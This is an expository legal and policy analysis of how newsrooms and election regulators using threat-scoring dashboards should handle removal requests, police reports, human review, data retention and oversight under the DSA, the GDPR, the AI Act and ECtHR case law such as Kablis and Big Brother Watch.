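Police can ask for removals without becoming trusted flaggers. Europol, the EU's police agency, has had an Internet Referral Unit since 2015. It searches the web for terrorist propaganda, content about people smuggling and, since 2021, right-wing terrorist and violent extremist material. When a post falls within Europol's mandate and appears to break a platform's terms of service, the unit refers it to the company, which decides whether to remove it. Europol keeps a copy in a system called Check the Web, where national police forces may be able to consult it.

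A referral is a request, so no court has to approve it. It also rests on the company's terms, which can prohibit lawful speech. A regulator that copied this method could get posts deleted that it had no legal power to ban. Other voluntary channels exist. *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) reports that a Commission study found 47 flagging schemes outside Article 22, four of them run by governmental organisations.

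#### Binding orders

Courts and administrative authorities issue orders under Article 9 of the DSA. The issuing authority must identify the post, explain why it is illegal and say how the platform and the author can challenge the order. The DSA itself requires the platform only to report what it did in response.

The regulation on terrorist content is much stricter. A national authority, which need not be a court, can order a platform to remove terrorist content within one hour anywhere in the EU. The platform must normally tell the author, who can challenge the order, but only after the post has been removed. The one-hour limit may be justified for a video of an attack in progress, but it leaves very little time to notice that a violent sentence is a quotation.

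#### The posts that Grigoriy Kablis could not share

The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Kablis v. Russia* (2019) shows what can go wrong when an authority blocks political posts by itself. In September 2015 Russian authorities arrested the governor of the Komi Republic and several other officials. Grigoriy Kablis, who lived in the regional capital, told the town administration that he planned a gathering of about fifty people to discuss the arrests. The town refused the location because of a general ban on events there. Kablis announced on his blog that people would meet anyway, and repeated the invitation on the social network VKontakte.

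The day before the meeting, VKontakte blocked his entire account on the orders of the communications regulator and a deputy Prosecutor General. On the day of the meeting, the company hosting his blog restricted three entries on orders from the prosecutor's office. About fifty people came, and the meeting was peaceful. The Russian courts upheld the blocking because he had called for participation in an unapproved event.

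The European Court of Human Rights treated the blocking as a prior restraint, even though people had already been able to read the posts, because the authorities acted before any court had ruled that the content was illegal. The Convention does not prohibit every prior restraint, but the Court examines them with particular care and accepts them only in exceptional circumstances.

The European Court of Human Rights found that Russian law lacked the necessary safeguards. Prosecutors could block a post over any breach of the rules on public events, however small, without showing a risk of disorder. They could also block a whole account without considering the lawful posts in it. The courts had a month to review a complaint, so a ruling might come after the event, when it would be useless. Two of the four blocked posts did not contain a call to take part. The Court unanimously found a violation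 of Article 10. It criticised similar blocking of opposition news sites in *OOO Flavus and Others v. Russia* (2020).

The voter's post could easily call people to a gathering, as Mr Kablis's did. If the regulator ordered its removal in the last week of the campaign and a court reviewed the order a month later, the voter would be in much the same position as Mr Kablis.

#### Whether the DSA has adequate safeguards

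In *Platforms, Online Surveillance, and the European Union*, Ó Fathaigh, Zeybek and colleagues (2026) argue that the DSA lets states act through platforms and so avoid limits that would apply if they acted directly. A platform that ignores a notice risks liability for illegal content, so it has a reason to delete the post even when the notice is doubtful. If the notice comes from a public body, the state can have the post removed without a court order. The DSA does not require a platform to say whether it deletes everything that authorities flag.

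The article notes that when authorities order a platform to provide information about a user under Article 10 of the DSA, they may withhold their reasons if giving them would interfere with a criminal investigation. It considers the special crisis measures in Articles 36 and 48 too loosely defined. It also objects to treating a post as removable merely because it fits a prohibited category, without the individual assessment that the Strasbourg court requires.

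A French ruling supports the point about incentives. In June 2020 France's Constitutional Council struck down the central part of a law that gave platforms 24 hours to remove manifestly illegal hate speech and one hour to remove some other content. It reasoned that such short deadlines would encourage companies to delete whatever people reported. Ó Fathaigh and colleagues also cite a letter the Commission sent to YouTube's parent company after war broke out between Israel and Hamas. The Commission urged the company to respond promptly to Europol's requests and mentioned possible penalties, but not the risk of censorship.

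The DSA addresses these objections. A notice must explain why the content is illegal, and the platform must assess the notice diligently and objectively. Platforms normally give users reasons for removing their posts. Users can complain to the platform, which must not leave the decision entirely to software, and can then go to an independent dispute body. Trusted flaggers must publish yearly reports on their notices and what platforms did with them, and a coordinator can revoke a flagger's trusted status if it sends poor notices. The article acknowledges most of these safeguards and does not claim that the DSA itself violates human rights.

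Appeals sometimes change the result. The Appeals Centre Europe, one of the dispute bodies, disagreed with platforms' decisions in more than 1,700 cases (Glismann, 2026, *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*). Users complain about both too much deletion and too little, so the figure doesn't measure censorship. However, the body's decisions do not bind platforms, and an appeal decided after election day comes too late, which is the fault the court found in *Kablis*.

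Defenders can also point out that none of the 90 flaggers is a police unit or Europol, although the article warned that both could get the status. The journal tentatively accepted the article in October 2023, before any coordinator had appointed a flagger, and the article has changed little since. Many flaggers are short of money, as the title *There is literally zero funding* (Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin, 2026) suggests, and have no state power. Victims also need somebody whose reports platforms will read, because ordinary reports achieve little.

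The fears about trusted flaggers have mostly not come true, although the Frontex plan could change that. The criticism is much stronger for informal referrals, because Article 22's reporting duties do not cover them. A user may learn that a post broke the platform's rules without learning that a public body had asked for its removal. The Global Network Initiative wants platforms to disclose when a trusted flagger is a public body, and extending this to every official referral would be sensible. The Initiative contrasts flagging with Article 9 orders, which it describes as subject to judicial oversight. That description slightly overstates the oversight, since an administrative authority can issue an order and a court may see it only later, if at all.

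### Reporting a post to the police

Article 18 of the DSA requires hosting providers, including platforms, to inform the authorities when they become aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime "involving a threat to the life or safety" of someone, and to hand over "all relevant information available". This does not apply to the operator of a dashboard, but national law may impose a reporting duty. In Germany, for example, it is an offence not to report certain planned crimes, including murder, while they can still be prevented.

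Ó Fathaigh and colleagues object that Article 18 does not define "all relevant information" and contains no procedural safeguards. BSA's *EU* (2026), a submission from a software industry group, makes a related complaint about differing national laws and the limited context providers have when judging a post. A company that is unsure what it must report may report too much, and its users will rarely find out.

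The national coordinators and the Commission have since tried to clarify the duty. The European Commission's *European Board for Digital Services adopts good practices* describes a September 2026 document with examples of warning signs (including preparations for a school shooting), advice on assessing them and channels for contacting the police. The listed offences also include the much broader category of public incitement to violence or hatred, and a provider still has to decide whether a particular post threatens anyone's safety.

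Under Article 18, a request to remove a post can also lead to a police report. If the newsroom notifies a platform that the voter's remark is a threat, the platform becomes aware of it and may send the voter's account details to the police. Anyone who files such a notice should be willing to defend a police report as well as the removal.

If a post announces that people will burn down the electoral office on Friday with the clerks inside, the newsroom and the regulator should both call the police quickly. They should give the police the post, a link, the time and the reason for concern, and leave out the author's older posts and everybody else's. Sending the police a weekly file of 4,000 flags would be different from reporting a specific threat, and would put wrongly flagged posts in front of officers, who might keep them for years, as the British police did with their records on John Catt.

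### Human review that can change the outcome

A person should decide before anyone acts on an individual post, but this protects the voter only if that person can and does disagree with the software. Suppose reviewers at the strict threshold reject 90% of the wrong flags and mistakenly reject 5% of the right ones. They keep 2,850 right flags and about 100 wrong ones, which raises precision from 75% to 97%. If they mostly trust the score, and reject only 30% of the wrong flags and 1% of the right ones, about 700 wrong flags remain and precision is 81%, although their office could still truthfully claim that a human had checked every flag.

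*Automation bias* is the tendency to defer to a machine. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task an aid that was usually right. Those participants missed events that the aid didn't flag, and followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. A reviewer who sees only flagged posts can't catch threats the classifier missed, but can avoid deferring to it when it flags a post wrongly.

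London police trials of live facial recognition offer a closer comparison. Fussey and Murray (2019) observed the trials, in which officers checked each match before acting on it. Of 42 matches, the officers rejected 16 and lost four people in the crowd. The check clearly helped, but 14 of the 22 people they stopped were still the wrong person.

Other evidence is more encouraging. In three Dutch experiments, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found that people were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. Civil servants tested soon after a national scandal over discriminatory software did not show this pattern. Deference therefore seems to depend on the setting, and people who know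 how a system fails may be less likely to defer to it. None of these studies tested people who review threats on social media.

Deferring to the dashboard's flags can have serious legal consequences. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A regulator whose staff confirm nearly every flag could face the same argument about its incitement scores. The EDPB does not rule out treating even a recommender system's choice of posts as a "decision" when the consequences are serious.

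A better procedure would hide the classifier's score until the reviewer has read the post and its conversation and recorded a judgement with a reason. Rejecting a flag must take no more paperwork than confirming one, and a manager who wants to overrule a rejection should need new evidence. The operator can add known harmless posts to the queue to measure how often reviewers wrongly confirm the flags on them. This procedure is stricter than the air passenger ruling, which doesn't require anyone to hide the match.

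At five minutes a post, reviewing 4,000 flags a week this way would take about 333 hours, or nine full-time staff. Most flags don't need a full review, because the operator only wants to count them. Staff can pick out apparent threats against an identifiable target in a quick first reading, and reserve the full review for posts that somebody proposes to act on. They should review urgent threats first.

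### What each operator may do

These rules assume that the law already allows the operator to collect and score the posts.

| Use | Newsroom | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a trend | Publish corrected totals with their range, and no figures small enough to point to individuals | The same, on dates fixed before the campaign |
| Name a speaker | Name a candidate or other influential figure after checking the account, reading the conversation and asking for comment. Do not name private voters on the strength of a flag | Never |
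| Question a platform | Ask about response times and recommendations, using totals | The same, using its powers over platforms. Do not send links to posts that are still online |
| Request removal | Send an ordinary notice only for an apparent threat that a person has reviewed | Use a formal order if national law provides one, for one post at a time, with reasons and court review fast enough to matter before the vote. Send no informal referrals |
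| Report to police | Report a credible threat to someone's life or safety after a person has read it, and at once if it is urgent | The same, under a law that permits the disclosure. A second reviewer checks reports that are not urgent |

The voter's remark belongs in the separate count of unclear posts, and neither operator has grounds to do more with it. If a second post from the same conversation gave a time and told people to bring petrol, a reviewer would have to read both posts together, and the right response could change within minutes.

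## Retention, oversight and complaints

A regulator that starts a campaign with a clear law and a well-tested classifier can still end up with an untested model and an archive of data that nobody has deleted. Some safeguards therefore have to apply for as long as the dashboard runs. The most detailed guidance on them comes from a case about private communications.

In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), campaign groups and journalists challenged Britain's bulk interception system before the European Court of Human Rights. The intelligence services copied huge quantities of messages crossing the country's borders and searched them by computer. The Court accepted that states may use bulk interception to protect national security, but found that the British system violated Article 8.

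### What the Court required

The Court described bulk interception as a gradual process in which the services collect messages, run search terms over them, have analysts read the results, and then keep or share those results. Article 8 applies throughout, but the interference grows at each step. The interference is not particularly serious when the services collect messages and immediately discard some of them. Safeguards are most needed when an analyst reads a message or studies a particular person.

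The Court therefore asked for "end-to-end safeguards". The authorities must assess necessity and proportionality at every stage. A body independent of the government must approve the operation at the outset, and independent bodies must supervise it and review it afterwards.

The British system lacked independent approval because a government minister signed the warrants. Warrant applications did not have to name even the categories of search terms. Analysts could also search for an identifiable person, for instance by email address, without anyone checking their reasons first. They had to record those reasons, and the official who inspected the system had praised the quality of these records. The Court still found this inadequate, so recording the reasons for a search does not replace approval in advance.

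### What carries over to public posts

The analogy with bulk interception is imperfect in both directions. A voter's public post deserves less protection than a private message, so a court might accept weaker safeguards for it. But the Court relaxed some of its usual rules because bulk interception aims to prevent threats, not to investigate a particular suspect or crime. For example, it did not require reasonable suspicion or a definition of the categories of people whose messages the state may intercept. A regulator that only counts threats could ask for the same allowances, since it has no particular suspect in mind either, but they would be much harder to claim for a regulator that keeps a list of flagged voters, because it is singling people out for something close to a crime.

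A regulator can meet the requirement of independent approval fairly easily. The Court did not require a judge, so a data protection authority could approve the scope of the monitoring. The regulator may be independent of the government, but it should not approve its own dashboard. The requirement makes little sense for a newsroom, because a state body that decided which newsrooms could monitor an election would endanger free expression more than most dashboards would.

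The Court did not require the state to notify everyone whose messages it had intercepted, provided that anyone who suspected interception could complain to an independent body. This rule suits a dashboard, since an operator that deletes usernames cannot notify the people who wrote the posts.

### How long to keep each kind of data

British rules normally allowed the intelligence services to keep intercepted material for up to two years. According to the judgment, reproduced on lagen.nu, the government said the actual periods were much shorter. Software deleted some messages at once and others after a few days, and usually deleted the material analysts had selected after a few months. The Court thought the published rules should have included these shorter periods. A dashboard operator should publish the retention periods it actually uses rather than a generous maximum.

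For a regulator that produces weekly totals, reasonable settings might be:

| Data | Keep for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Usernames and profiles | Delete on arrival, leaving a random code that changes weekly | Counting separate accounts |
| Posts below the threshold | 7 days after the week ends | Drawing the validation sample |
| Flagged posts | 30 days | Review and complaints |
| Individual scores | Until a reviewer labels the post, or until its deletion | The reviewer's label replaces the score |
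| Labelled validation samples, without account codes | Until the final report | Relabelling if the definition changes |
| Totals and error rates | Permanently, if no group is small enough to identify anyone | Comparison with later elections |
| Access logs | One year after monitoring ends | Independent review |

These periods are a starting point and do not come from any statute. Thirty days is a compromise, because a shorter period leaves less data that could leak but gives a voter less time to complain. If staff report a threat to the police, they can keep a record of what they sent and when, and delete their copy of the post after 30 days unless the law requires them to preserve it. A newsroom may need to keep the posts behind a published story longer, in case it has to defend the story in court.

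Deletion should be automatic and should cover backups and exported spreadsheets. The police in *Catt* could not reliably find every mention of one man in their own database. An operator can test its system by planting a few invented posts and searching for them after the deletion date.

### Access, searches and new keywords

Most staff need only the chart. Reviewers need the text of flagged posts and, when they assess a possible threat, the surrounding conversation. Only the person who maintains the system needs access to the full week's collection, and the software should log every export from it.

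The regulator's dashboard should not allow searches by author. If a law permits such a search in an emergency, a second official should approve it beforehand, and the log should record the name searched, the reason, both officials and the result. Several judges of the European Court of Human Rights wrote separately that internal approval was not enough for searches about identifiable people. Their view is persuasive where the search concerns a voter's political posts, and the regulator could ask a judge to approve the search whenever there is time.

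Searching for a clerk's name to find threats against her is different from searching for what she has written, and the log should show which kind of search an official made. The log also needs protection, because a list of everyone officials have looked up is sensitive.

Keywords determine whose posts the dashboard collects, much as search terms determine which messages an analyst can read. The Court accepted that intelligence services use too many search terms, and change them too often, to list each one in advance, but it required them to list the categories of terms. An election dashboard might use only a few hundred keywords, so the regulator can show the approving body all of them.

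Before adding a keyword, staff should try it on one day's posts and record how many extra posts it collects and how many of those contain threats. The word "count", for example, would also collect many posts about calories. The outside body can then approve or refuse the keyword. An urgent addition, such as the name of a polling station that somebody has just attacked, could be used for 48 hours while the body decides.

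### Supervision, complaints and an end date

The Court was satisfied with how Britain supervised interception once it was under way. A commissioner who had held high judicial office inspected all nine interception agencies in 2016 and examined 970 warrants, equal to 61% of those in force at the end of the year. Inspectors read the analysts' reasons and interviewed staff. The commissioner could only make recommendations, but agencies had two months to report what they had done about them.

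A separate tribunal could order an agency to stop intercepting someone's messages, destroy the records and pay compensation. Anyone could complain to it without proving they had been monitored. This division of work suggests that an advisory committee like Viginum's can supervise usefully, as long as another independent body can issue binding orders.

A voter who wants a correction should start with the operator. Under the GDPR, people can ask a controller to correct inaccurate data about them, although national journalism exemptions may limit this right against a newsroom. The voter would want to challenge the label on the post rather than its text, which is accurate because the voter wrote it. The voter could send the operator a link to the post, and someone who had not labelled it before could read the conversation and decide on the label again.

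The GDPR normally gives a controller a month to answer, which could take the case past election day. Three working days would be a better target during a campaign. If the operator has already sent the post to the police or a platform, it should tell them about the correction. It should also record the error, but it must not use complaints to estimate the error rate, because few wrongly flagged voters will know they have something to complain about. A dissatisfied voter can go to the data protection authority or a court.

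British interception warrants expired after three or six months unless the minister renewed them, and an application for renewal had to assess the interception's value so far. The regulator's monitoring could end by default two weeks after the vote. To extend it, the regulator should have to show, for example, how many credible threats the dashboard found that neither the electoral office nor the platforms had already reported. Evidence that threats are continuing would not be enough, because they could continue even if the dashboard contributed nothing.

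### Publishing keywords and thresholds

Every operator can publish its categories, labelling guide, model version, retention periods and error rates for each language, though keywords and thresholds are harder to publish. A regulator should also publish the number of complaints, corrections and searches for named people.

Publishing the dashboard's phrase list and threshold lets outsiders check for bias. A critic could notice that the list contains one party's slogans and not another's, or that a change in the threshold explains a sudden rise in the dashboard's figures. Voters could also work out roughly which posts the regulator collects, which makes the monitoring more foreseeable.

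The objection to disclosing the keywords and threshold is that people will adapt. Someone planning an attack could misspell the electoral office's name, while pranksters could fill their posts with listed words to inflate the chart. If the classifier is publicly available, anyone who knows the threshold can reword a threat until it scores below 0.8. In *Big Brother Watch*, the British and Dutch governments argued that having to explain search terms, even in a confidential application, would seriously restrict bulk interception. That argument is much weaker for an election dashboard, because its main keywords are the names of candidates and institutions, which anybody could guess.

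Coded slang is the exception, since a group may abandon a phrase once it appears on an official list. The regulator could publish the ordinary election terms and the threshold during the campaign, and the slang after the vote. The supervisor would see everything from the start. If people begin to game the threshold, the regulator can change it, as long as it measures the error rates again and marks the change on the chart.

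#### When a newsroom has sources to protect

A newsroom may learn a code phrase from someone inside an extremist group. If only five people use the phrase, publishing it could expose the source, so the newsroom should withhold it, perhaps permanently. The newsroom's search logs can be just as sensitive because they show whom reporters are investigating. An outside expert bound by confidentiality could audit the system without giving a state supervisor access to those logs.

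In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the Court found that the British system also violated Article 10 (Voorhoof, 2021). It compared a search deliberately aimed at a journalist's confidential material to a search of the journalist's home or workplace. Before such a search, a judge or similar independent body must find an overriding public interest and consider whether a less intrusive measure would be enough. The same principle should apply if the police demand the newsroom's database, because it contains reporters' unpublished notes and keywords as well as public posts.

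A newsroom can justify keeping particular words and searches secret to protect its sources, but source protection does not justify hiding its threshold or error rates, because they do not identify any source.

### What the AI Act requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. It prohibits a few uses and imposes detailed duties on "high-risk" ones, which it lists partly in an annex, Annex III. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for the uses in that annex from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. (It is separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR that share its name.)

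#### Newsroom, regulator and police

Annex III does not list journalism, so the newsroom's dashboard is not high-risk merely because it scores political speech. The annex lists systems intended to influence an election or how people vote, but measuring threats is a different purpose. The regulator's weekly totals probably fall outside the annex for the same reasons.

The police are in a different position, because the annex covers systems they use to profile people when detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May and consulted on them until 23 July, according to the lawyers Salgado Areias and Sousa Costa. One of the Commission's examples of a police tool is software that monitors posts and flags users for "potential extremist affiliation". The Commission calls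 this profiling, which would make the software high-risk.

Other examples concern tools that flag content, including one that picks out online advertisements likely to involve human trafficking. The Commission reasons that this tool filters material without judging how reliable it is as evidence. A police dashboard that scored single posts and kept no names might benefit from similar reasoning, but the comparison is uncertain because a tool that doesn't evaluate evidence could still profile people.

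The examples do not mention newsrooms or media regulators. A regulator that scored named voters on behalf of the police would struggle to argue that the system was not high-risk merely because a regulator ran it. Intelligence services may fall outside the AI Act, since it exempts systems used exclusively for national security, but the Convention still applies to them, as it did in *Big Brother Watch*. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, concludes that such services appear to use AI on public and private data almost entirely in secret. The evidence is necessarily indirect and includes leaks and procurement notices.

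#### Duties that already apply

The AI Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and the rules for enforcing them since August 2026, according to the European Commission. One prohibition bans predicting that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. A dashboard that ranked voters by how likely they were to become violent, using only their posting habits, could breach this prohibition, whoever ran the dashboard.

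Operators must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Since the Omnibus, they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Useful training for dashboard staff would cover the classifier's known errors and include practice in rejecting its flags.

The Act's transparency duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia* (Piñeiro, 2026) explains that these duties help people recognise when they are interacting with AI. They do not require an operator to tell voters that software has scored their posts. A newsroom that publishes AI-written text on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

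The Omnibus also lets operators process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic data, would not work. An operator that wanted to find out voters' ethnicity to compare error rates would probably not meet these conditions, because volunteers can write test posts in their own dialects.

#### Duties still to come

From December 2027, providers of the high-risk systems in Annex III will need a quality management system and a conformity assessment before putting those systems on the market. According to the digital rights group Access Now, organisations that use these systems will have to ensure human oversight, monitor the systems and sometimes inform the people affected.

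The high-risk duties will cover systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A police force that launched a profiling dashboard in 2027 could therefore run it for more than two years before those duties applied. Until then, most of the legal limits on such dashboards will come from human-rights and data protection law.

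### Signs that the safeguards are failing

In *Big Brother Watch*, the Court said that it would consider how a system operates in practice, including any evidence of abuse. A reviewer can look for warning signs in the dashboard's own records:

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The keyword list keeps growing | New slogans or candidates | How many threats each new word found, and who approved it |
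| Flags jump after a model update | A real event in the same week | The old and new versions' results on the same posts |
| Staff repeatedly search for one person | That person is receiving threats | Whether they searched for threats against the person or posts by the person |
| Reviewers reject no alerts | Someone has already removed the obvious mistakes | A random sample of confirmed flags |
| Logged reasons are identical | Many searches about one incident | Whether the approving official ever refused a search |
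| Posts remain after their deletion date | A complaint or police case is open | The oldest post in the system, including backups |
| Nobody complains | Few people have been affected | Whether voters can find the notice and the complaint form |

A small change in the model can cause a large jump in the number of flagged posts. If an update raised the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.22%, the election dashboard would flag about 1,200 more posts a week, even if what voters wrote had not changed. The operator should therefore run both versions on the same week's posts before switching, which is possible only if the vendor keeps the old version available.

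At the strict threshold, a quarter of flags are wrong, so 20 flags drawn at random have only a 0.3% chance of all being right. A reviewer who confirms 20 such flags in a row is almost certainly not checking them properly. This calculation does not apply to posts that colleagues have already picked out as apparent threats, because they will have removed many of the wrong flags.

A supervisor who finds one of these signs should be able to suspend the affected function while staff investigate. The regulator can turn off searches for named people without stopping the weekly count, and can return to the previous model if a new one has raised the number of flags for no clear reason.
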